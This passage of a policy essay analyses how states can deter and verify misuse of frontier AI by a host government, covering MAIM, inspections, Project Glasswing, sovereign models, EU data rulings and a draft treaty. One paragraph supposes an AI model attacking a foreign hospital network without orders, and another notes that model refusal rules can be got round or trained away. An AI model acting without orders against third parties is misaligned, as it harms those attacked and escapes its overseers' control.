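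Progress may also become easier to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, a model that takes 100,000 processors to train today would take 1,000 in two years, which a government could hide far more easily. Developers might also learn to spread training over many small sites.

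For now, most AI computing sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, which a rival can find. Barnett also notes that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a rival might notice a secret programme if they disappeared into it. Military sites are harder to check, because a government may refuse to let outsiders count the chips there even if it is hiding nothing.

Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that a rival could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because China would need the threat to get inspections, but could not credibly threaten to attack a forbidden project until inspections let it detect one. China could avoid this problem by threatening something else that Washington values, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail, and more dangerous.

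Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility increases the risk of war. They say that the race to superintelligence creates this risk with or without MAIM, and that the openness they recommend would reduce it. They are probably right that MAIM did not cause the problem. Even so, a rival that cannot tell whether the host has begun an intelligence recursion will struggle to deter one, and may attack too early because it fears noticing too late.

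### When knowledge calms a rival and when it provokes one

The same information can make an attack less likely or more likely. In a simple model, the rival attacks if:

p × e × L > W

- p is its estimate of the chance that the host will come to dominate it.
- e is the share of that danger that an attack would remove.
- L is what it would lose if the host dominated it.
- W is the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war.

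If L is 100, W is 20 and e is 0.5, the rival attacks when it thinks p, the chance of being dominated, is above 40%. Evidence that the host's lead is small lowers p and calms the rival. For example, American officials who know that open Chinese models are only months behind on cyber tasks have little reason to panic about either side's lead. Evidence of an intelligence recursion raises p and alarms the rival.

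A rival can also become more dangerous without learning anything new about the host's aims. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the host is trying to dominate it, and that it will know for certain in a year. Domination would be a loss of 100 to the rival, and an attack would halve that danger but bring a loss of 20. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 5. Waiting, and attacking only if the host proves hostile, is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 − 20) = 15, so the rival waits. Now suppose it learns that the host will have moved its computers into underground bunkers by next year, so that an attack then would remove only a tenth of the danger. A later attack would gain 10 and lose 20, so waiting is worth nothing and the rival attacks now.

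*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival would have only missile threats left, which would be dangerously unstable. A host that wants to protect its data centres may therefore be safest doing so early, before anyone sees much to fear in them.

The Cold War gave each side a reason to wait that an AI race might remove. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two mathematically. A government that could destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons with probability f would find a surprise attack worthwhile only if it valued victory at more than:

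(cost of striking + (1 − f) × damage from retaliation) ÷ f

If an attacker would lose 10 by striking and another 1,000 if the other side retaliated, victory would have to be worth 9,100 to justify the strike when f is 0.1, but only about 122 when f is 0.9. Weapons that would survive an attack therefore deter a first strike, and a state that has them can wait safely. The paper assumes that a country that lost the race to human-level AI could not strike back, so waiting would not keep it safe.

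That assumption may be wrong. Delaney points out that a government can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead. If Chinese leaders were confident of this, they could watch an American lead grow without feeling they had to act. They would get this confidence mainly by testing their own submarines, missiles and command systems, which would require nothing from Washington.

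### The transparency–security trade-off

A host that wants to reassure a rival may have to reveal information that would help the rival attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this problem in a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promises without making that state easier to defeat. If no level of monitoring does both, no agreement will be acceptable to both sides, even if both would like to stop building weapons.

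One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of that year, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the UN inspectors who could have confirmed this. He had reason to fear that the inspectors would help the United States find targets. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US agents had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

AI data centres create the same problem. An inspector who wanted to confirm that a site was not training a forbidden model might need to know how many chips it had, how they were connected, who worked there and where its power came from. A saboteur would want the same information. In the model above, inspections can therefore make an attack more attractive. At first the rival thinks the chance of being dominated is 45%, and an attack would remove half the danger, so by attacking it gains 22.5 and loses 20.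 After the host lets in inspectors, the rival's estimate falls to 30%, but what it learns would let an attack remove 80% of the danger, so the gain rises to 24. If its estimate had fallen to 20%, the gain would have been 16, less than the loss, and the inspections would have worked.

The rival might also use what it learns to catch up, since spying to monitor progress is hard to separate from spying to steal technology. The host would regard stolen weights as a serious loss, but the theft could make an attack less likely. A comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article describes stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the capability gap that the rival fears.

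Under MAIM, the host would handle the trade-off by tolerating the vulnerability. Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could reasonably oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that China can see into their projects and could sabotage them without missiles. But a company that Chinese agents could penetrate would probably be exposed to criminals and other governments too. Wildeford and Delaney also see risks in the opposite policy, in which Washington would harden its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation.

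### What a host could show

Patell and Guest argue that reassurance only needs to make a rival confident enough not to start a war, and only until circumstances change. A rival that expects to catch up in two years, for example, only needs to believe that the host will leave it alone until then.

One suggestion is to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want a model to behave. American models would be meant to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, and a rival could read the rule. However, users often find ways around such rules, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A model that would not plan an attack might still invent a material or drone that made the attack possible. The rule would therefore signal the government's attitude more than it would limit what the government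 could do.

Regular talks could also help, although officials lose nothing by making promises. Because intentions can change, a rival that meets American officials every few months has better evidence of current intentions than one that relies on a speech from several years ago. Washington could also learn whether anyone believed its promises while there was still time to offer something stronger.

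Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a technical way to ease the trade-off. A sealed processor on each AI chip could report how the chip had been used in a form that other governments could verify. It might prove that the chip had followed an agreed rule without revealing the model it ran. To prevent cheating, each side could supply its own version of the processor, and the chip would shut down if their outputs differed.

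Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they sampled one in 1,000 and someone had slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 doctored chips, it would be more than 99%. Small-scale cheating would be easier to hide, but a few chips are not enough to train a frontier model.

The sealed processors may take several years to develop, and they would provide no information about chips without them. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of data centres and expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden ones. A rival with that register would again have a list of targets, though it could find most of the large sites in satellite images anyway. The inspectors would also need a treaty.

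A host could instead give a rival less reason to fear coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If each country could survive the other's lead, neither would have to treat every new capability report as a reason to attack.

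### The Soviet warning about the Kalahari

A rival can also pass what it knows to someone who can use it. In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and almost no way to pressure it. On 6 August, its embassy in Washington gave the Carter administration a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asking for help stopping the test. Moscow also approached other Western governments and publicly accused South Africa within days.

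American officials could check Brezhnev's claim themselves. They photographed the site and reached a similar conclusion. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then pressed South Africa to stop. France had particular influence because French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station, and the French foreign minister warned publicly that a test would have serious consequences for relations. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to carry out any nuclear explosion. South African engineers abandoned the site.

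Western pressure stopped the activity that satellites could see, but the weapons programme continued in laboratories. South Africa went on to build six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled around 1990 as it prepared to end white minority rule. According to later South African accounts, the scientists had not yet produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in August 1977 and were planning a trial without a nuclear explosion. The government therefore gave up little by cancelling the trial.

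The warning succeeded as far as it did because the rival and South Africa's Western partners wanted the same thing, and because those partners could confirm the evidence quickly. A similar warning about AI might work if a smaller country or a company were the culprit. For example, if Chinese intelligence discovered that a Gulf state was using American models to attack its neighbours' power grids, it could tell Washington, which could cut off the Gulf state's access. Such a warning would be much less useful against the host state itself. South Africa depended on Western governments for technology and investment, but neither the United States nor China has a stronger partner to whom a rival could complain. Beijing could take evidence of American misuse to Washington's allies, but they would want to confirm it, which would be much harder than photographing a test site.

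### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. According to VOA, the channel was not yet operating in November. As of December, it is unclear whether it has opened.

If it does open, its clearest use would be after an accident. Suppose an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network without orders, much as models have attacked real organisations during tests. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to an American data centre and assume the US government was behind it. A quick message from the US government could explain what had happened and help them stop the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Chinese officials would be more likely to believe the message if it came before they had noticed anything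 and included technical details they could check in their own records.

Neither government would learn from such messages how close the other was to an intelligence recursion, which is what a rival most needs to know under MAIM. Sharing test methods, which Washington and Beijing planned to discuss in November, would be a little more informative. If both sides ran the same tests, each could better understand the other's published results without either having to reveal where its data centres were or hand over a model. But each government could still keep its strongest models out of the tests.

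Cold War practice suggests that such a channel can last even between hostile governments. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might start a war. But a channel is useful only if officials answer. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. An AI system spreading across foreign networks could do serious damage while a ministry decided whether to answer.

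For now, each country probably learns about the other's AI mainly from published system cards, open models and its own spies. Neither government can safely discuss its spies' reports with the other.

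## Using the knowledge for defence and independent supply

A government that learns of a foreign model's capabilities can, without confronting the host state, repair its own networks and arrange other supplies of AI in case the host cuts it off. Both measures are forms of deterrence by denial. In the earlier formula, they lower the host's gain, B, whereas sanctions and exposure are meant to raise the penalty it expects. A government can take these defensive measures alone, without proving anything to its allies or revealing how it learned of the danger.

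Suppose again that breaking into a country's power grid is worth 40 to the host, which expects a penalty of only 18 because other governments will probably not respond. If the attack is sure to work, the host goes ahead. If repairs cut the chance of success below 45%, the average gain falls below 18 and the host holds back. Without any expected penalty, repairs would deter the host only if they made success very unlikely, because failed attempts are cheap. In AISI's tests, a typical attempt on its hardest simulated network cost a few hundred dollars.

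### How a repair defeats an attack

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations and offered up to $100 million of free use.

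The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a free code library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so an attacker could have set up a convincing fake bank website. The library's developers then released a fix, and devices that have it reject the forged certificates. An intelligence agency that had been saving the same flaw would no longer be able to use it against those devices.

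Most of the flaws Anthropic finds have not reached that point. It scans open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and publishes its progress on a dashboard. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) reported for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
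| The firms or Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 14%, counting only serious flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard also counts fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, which may explain part of the difference.

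Maintainers are often volunteers, and false alarms take up their time. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, often because they had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL software, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November, 19 of which described no vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of reports fell between October and November because the company found many duplicates.

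Organisations repair code faster when they own it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic claimed that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some partners and counts flaws whether or not anyone had fixed them.

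Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners. The repairs may have come in time, or attackers may have had little use for most of the flaws.

Fixing some of the flaws may barely reduce what the host could gain. Suppose there are ten routes into a power company, each needing three separate flaws, and the defenders have fixed half of all the flaws at random. Each route then has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of still working, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. If the defenders had fixed 90% of the flaws, that chance would be about 1%. Real flaws are not random or independent, but a half-finished repair programme will often leave the attacker a way in. Power and water companies may take longest to finish. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew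 (*Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*) that such companies find it "really, really difficult" to patch their systems.

### Foreign members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to British banks within days of the April launch, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026). Japan's three largest banks were next, and CNA's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month*, citing the Nikkei newspaper, reported that they had probably learned of their access from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, during his visit to Tokyo. If so, the host government was helping to give foreign banks the means to defend themselves.

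On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Japanese government was among the new members, and its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the country was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

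Ten days later the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign users. When Washington first eased the order, more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5 until September, more than three months after Anthropic proposed giving it access. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA was not given, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

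In October Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move to a new access tier that has the fewest safeguards and includes Mythos 5.1. If the change applied to foreign members, they may have caught up about five weeks after the model's release.

Glasswing membership matters less for widely shared software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a hospital in a country with no Glasswing member gets the same update as a bank in Tokyo. But a country still has to find the flaws in software that only it uses, such as an old benefits system or the controls of a national railway, and for that it needs a capable model or a partner who has one.

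### What a report alone would have allowed

A government can learn from a capability report that it should act quickly and which kinds of attack to expect. Japan and the Bank of England did not need access to Mythos to begin responding to it. On 12 May Katayama said that Japan would set up a working group on the threat the model posed to its financial system. The group planned to meet that week, about three weeks before Katayama announced that the government had access. In April the governor of the Bank of England was urging regulators to assess the danger quickly.

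Nor did most of the protective measures that Anthropic recommended in May: installing updates sooner, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping detailed logs. Publicly available models could also find many flaws. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

However, reports rarely give a flaw's location. Anthropic's ledger lists each finding as a hash, a string of characters that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details. The ledger names the affected software only when the disclosure period ends, usually after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix. Until then, an official reading it can learn that thousands of flaws exist but not whether her own ministry runs the affected software.

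It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than publicly available models were. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with it as with Claude Opus 4.6, but in a different version of Firefox and perhaps with more effort. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic has not released the data needed to check it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security).

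AISI's tests are better evidence of a gap in carrying out whole attacks, because Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack that earlier models could not complete. A government with only a report and an older model could probably still find many flaws, but it would be less able to tell which ones an attacker could combine into a break-in.

### Plans for independent models

An independent supply of AI reduces what the host gains by withholding its models or threatening to do so. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Britain and the EU are trying to build some of their own AI capacity.

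RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June 2026 a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would help design Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. Its budget and completion date are unclear. Barnett puts the number of processors needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000. If each costs $50,000 to $100,000 to install, including its share of the building and power supply, the hardware alone would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $10 billion.

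The EU has a clearer budget. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The total of about $35 billion would be $5 billion for each of seven sites, enough for 50,000 to 100,000 processors per site on the same assumption. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

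These centres will probably not open before 2028, since the EU still has to choose the builders, and large sites often take a year or more to build. Suppose the EU ordered a centre with as much computing power as an American company had at the time. If the company's computing power then grew 2.5-fold a year, the centre would have 16% as much as the company two years later. The EU could order more, but large-scale joint borrowing would face political and legal obstacles, including a rule that all member states must agree on the long-term budget.

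Europe, Britain and Japan would also buy most of their processors from Nvidia, so Washington could block further sales. Processors already installed would keep running, which would protect these countries from a sudden cutoff, just as America's stock would protect it from a chip embargo. Brookings suggests that middle powers build shared chip reserves.

| Source of supply | Likely cost | When it could matter | What the host could still withhold |
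|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's own model | $0.5–10 billion for hardware, if it aims for the frontier | Unclear, probably not before 2028 if it needs a new computing centre | New American chips |
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | 2028 or later | New American chips |
| Published models | Free to download, plus computers to run them | Now | Future models |

Stanford FSI reports that many countries are far from able to carry out their plans for sovereign AI, because the projects often lack clear funding and technical expertise. It suggests that governments decide which tasks need only "good enough" AI. A model a year behind the frontier could translate documents or help answer tax questions, but it would be a poor defence against a host using the newest model to search for security flaws.

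### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the quickest alternative because the developer cannot take back a copy. Singapore's national AI programme is building on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

AISI estimates from its cyber tests that the best recent open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so on that estimate an open model would have matched it between August and November. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, would have an open equivalent between January and April 2027.

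RUSI considers the evidence that open models lag closed ones by only months to be disputed, and notes that closed models keep an advantage in the hardest reasoning about exploits. The lag is also measured from public release, so if an American agency gets a model three months before everyone else, a country that relies on open models is seven to ten months behind that agency.

Suppose a fix takes two weeks to write, Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and another six weeks to reach most machines. A country that gets the newest model at the same time as the host could close a flaw about two months after the host first found it, while a country relying on an open model five months behind would need about seven. Installing updates a month sooner would halve the first country's exposure but reduce the second's by only a seventh.

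Open models also reach criminals on the same day as defenders. Many of the best are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing new ones, perhaps on Beijing's orders. Copies already downloaded would still work but would fall further behind each month.

Even an inferior substitute model could make a government more willing to publish evidence of misuse. In the earlier example, an ally would gain 10 on average by publishing but would lose model access worth 15, so it stayed silent. If an open model could replace 8 of that 15, the loss would be 7 and the ally would publish. But the open model would not help AISI examine the next closed American model, so the ally would still know less about what the host did afterwards.

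### Where defence fails

Software is unusually easy to defend because one fix works on every copy of the same program. A government that learns that a foreign model is very persuasive can warn its voters and look for fake accounts, but it has no comparable fix that would stop the model's arguments from working.

Defence also does little to protect the host's own citizens from their government. Fixes to Firefox or wolfSSL protect Americans from hackers, including government hackers. But an agency does not need a software flaw to buy data, get it with a court order or take it from its own records. Foreign governments cannot repair the systems that hold this data, and a British frontier model would not make American surveillance any less useful to the White House.

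New weapons are hard to defend against because a capability report may show that a model can help design a pathogen without showing which one. A government can stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, but it may need months or years to produce a vaccine. A new kind of drone would pose a similar problem, since the government might have to develop and build a counter while the host was already improving the design.

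Even when foreign governments are defending against cyberattacks, the host can withhold the model that finds the next flaw. Trump's executive order lets American agencies examine powerful models before anyone else, and ENISA's experience shows how long a foreign defender may then wait for access. An agency could use that time to look for flaws in foreign networks and keep them secret. The longer the host's lead, the more of these flaws it will have found when a foreign government starts looking.

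## Laws and agreements that attach consequences to information

Protests, sanctions and exposure all depend on a government deciding to act after it learns of misuse. Responding has immediate drawbacks and uncertain benefits, so the host can expect the government to hesitate. A law or treaty can instead set the consequences in advance. A judge or regulator then applies them when misuse is found, and a minister who wants to avoid a dispute with the host has to change the law, usually in public.

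Attaching consequences by law raises the chance of a response in the earlier formula. When ministers responded only one time in five with a penalty of 100, the host's expected penalty was 18, well below its gain of 40. If a law instead imposes a penalty of 60 four times in five, with the same 90% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is about 43, slightly more than the gain. But courts can be slow, and if only half of the penalty arrives in time, the expected penalty falls to about 22.

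Legislators can also weaken required sanctions once they take effect. A 1994 American law required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. When India tested in May 1998, President Clinton imposed them within days. Pakistan tested later that month anyway. By July, Congress had exempted credits for food exports, as American wheat farmers wanted, and in October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions.

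### Snowden and the data-transfer rulings

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. One programme, PRISM, let American intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' data from companies such as Facebook, Microsoft and Google. European governments protested. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called President Obama in October after reports that the NSA had monitored her phone. German officials then spent months seeking an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other but did not get one.

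In January 2014 Obama issued an order that let agencies use data collected in bulk for only six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. It also gave foreigners some of the privacy protections that Americans had. PRISM and bulk collection continued. Obama was also under pressure from Congress and American technology companies, so the European protests were only partly responsible for these limited changes.

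Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used EU law to challenge Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. Companies could send personal data abroad freely only if the destination protected it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission had decided that American companies met this test if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles, an arrangement called Safe Harbour. Schrems complained to Ireland's data regulator because Facebook has its European headquarters in Dublin. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because he could not show that the NSA had looked at his data.

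Ireland's High Court referred the case to the EU's highest court in July 2014, according to FRA's *CJEU* (2015). The EU court struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. National regulators may examine a transfer even when the Commission has approved the destination, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission’s US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015).

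EU law tested what the host state's law allowed, so Schrems did not have to prove that anyone had spied on him. It was enough that American law gave agencies general access to people's messages and gave Europeans no way to challenge this in court. Evidence of actual surveillance is hard to get, as the plaintiffs who lost in the US Supreme Court in February 2013 had found.

The Commission and the US government replaced Safe Harbour with a deal called Privacy Shield in 2016. The US gave written assurances about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints. In July 2020 the court struck that down too, because American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give intelligence agencies binding orders. President Biden responded in October 2022 with an order that required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate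 and created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the agencies. The Commission approved a third deal, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

| Step | What knowledge contributed | What control of the market contributed | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, 2013 | Leaks revealed the programmes | Very little | Limits on the use of bulk data, with collection continuing |
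| Ruling of 2015 | The leaks prompted the complaint | Companies lost their main permission to send data | Written assurances and an ombudsperson |
| Ruling of 2020 | Little that was new, since the American laws were public | Companies lost the replacement | Binding limits and a review court |

The leaks started the process, but the stronger concessions came after European court rulings put trade at risk. *Safe harbour decision rocks US tech giants* (Rogers) describes how Facebook, Microsoft and Google relied on the first deal as a cheap and simple way to get data from Europe. The rulings gave such companies a reason to want the US government to compromise.

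The penalty was milder than it looked, partly because many companies kept sending data under standard contracts that EU law also accepts. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on these contracts and ordered it to stop the transfers, but the Commission approved the new deal before the deadline. Each time the court struck down an arrangement, the Commission negotiated another, so Washington had reason to expect that any disruption would be temporary.

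The number of foreign surveillance targets under the law behind PRISM also rose, from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 269,000 in 2023, according to the US intelligence agencies' annual statistics. The EU won limits on how the agencies worked and a way to file complaints, but the review court came nine years after the first leak, which would be a very long time in AI.

The EU's General Court upheld the third deal in September 2025, rejecting the first challenge to it, by the French politician Philippe Latombe. The judges accepted bulk collection without prior approval as long as a court could review it afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Latombe appealed to the higher court that had struck down the earlier deals. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States as a party to the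 case. In June 2026 Microsoft won permission to help defend the deal, according to Grande's *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact* (2026).

A more serious threat came that month, when the US Supreme Court, in Trump v. Slaughter, allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American companies' promises under the deal. Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* reports that Schrems's organisation, noyb, asked the European Commission to withdraw its approval of the deal and plans to sue. American and European officials said in November that the ruling did not threaten the deal, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

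The European officials have an interest in saying so, because withdrawing approval would disrupt their own economy. The General Court judged the deal as it stood in 2023, so the Commission has to decide whether later American changes matter, which is again a political choice. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, had already called the deal politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. A president could also revoke the 2022 order that the deal relies on.

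### What the EU AI Act can do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also works through access to the European market. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

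These powers give European officials a legal right to information that AISI can only request. The criteria are also public, whereas the American executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold. But RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI may get more voluntary cooperation partly because it cannot punish anyone, so the threat of penalties can make information harder to get.

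The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. By early December it appears to have issued no fines and ordered no frontier model withdrawn. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission chooses whether to act, so the Act's consequences are less automatic than those of the data-transfer rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no outside rules can bind a US government that regards control of its own AI as a strategic necessity.

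Few other places have comparable laws. Schwab and her colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required a developer to have its model evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they found had the power to act on their findings.

Market access may also give Europe less influence over AI than it did over data. Companies rebuilt their systems to meet European privacy rules and then had little reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork. Others reply that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive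 to vary by country. This reply is stronger for frontier models, but the code covers how companies build models, not how governments use them.

The AI Act binds companies and excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the AI Office found that an American model could break into power grids, it could require better safeguards for the version sold in Europe, but an American agency could go on using a version without them. The Act's reach also depends on a company offering the model in the EU. Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and European regulators have little power over a model that stays in the United States.

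The data-transfer rules influenced American policy because they made trade depend on the host's own law. The EU could try the same with AI, for example by letting European hospitals and ministries buy American models only while American law protected them from a sudden cutoff. But the data rules restricted something American companies wanted, while this rule would restrict a product Europeans want. It would be more credible if Europeans had a good substitute.

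### Four ways to bind the host

Several researchers have proposed arrangements that would limit the host government itself. The table compares what each arrangement would check and how much it would leave to later decisions.

| Proposal | What others would verify | Who acts | What happens automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty from MIRI | Where AI chips are and whether anyone is using them for forbidden training | Inspectors and a council led by the United States and China | Owners must switch off chips that inspectors cannot check |
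| Rules built into chips | That chips contain the agreed rules and nobody has tampered with them | The chip | The chip refuses forbidden work |
| Allied shutdown rights | Whether the host still gives allies access to its models | Allied governments | Nothing with an ordinary switch, but chips with expiring licences stop unless allies renew them |
| Models that refuse | That the model has the agreed limits and the host cannot remove them | The model | The model refuses to help attack another state |

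### Inspections under a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored site. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results.

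If inspectors could not tell how a site was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Other countries would not first have to prove a violation, a requirement that makes sanctions hard to organise. The remaining penalties would be discretionary. A council that starts with only the United States and China could call for sanctions, and any member with credible evidence could resort to sabotage or military strikes, which the council would review afterwards.

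The council could also order an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But its members would have to decide by consensus, so either host could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

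A host would sign if it feared superintelligence enough to give up the chance of building it first. Signing would also let it keep buying AI chips, which outsiders could not do. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither host government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to such terms, and that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty even though sanctions followed.

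The main objection to the treaty as a constraint on host-state misuse is that it mostly limits new models. Verifying that nobody is training a more powerful model is much easier than verifying how existing ones are used. The American government could comply fully and still use its current models to watch citizens or attack foreign networks. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, where such misuse would be most likely. As an early step towards the treaty, its drafters suggest a joint American and Chinese pledge not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or election systems. The pledge addresses misuse more directly, but they describe no way to verify it.

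### Rules built into chips

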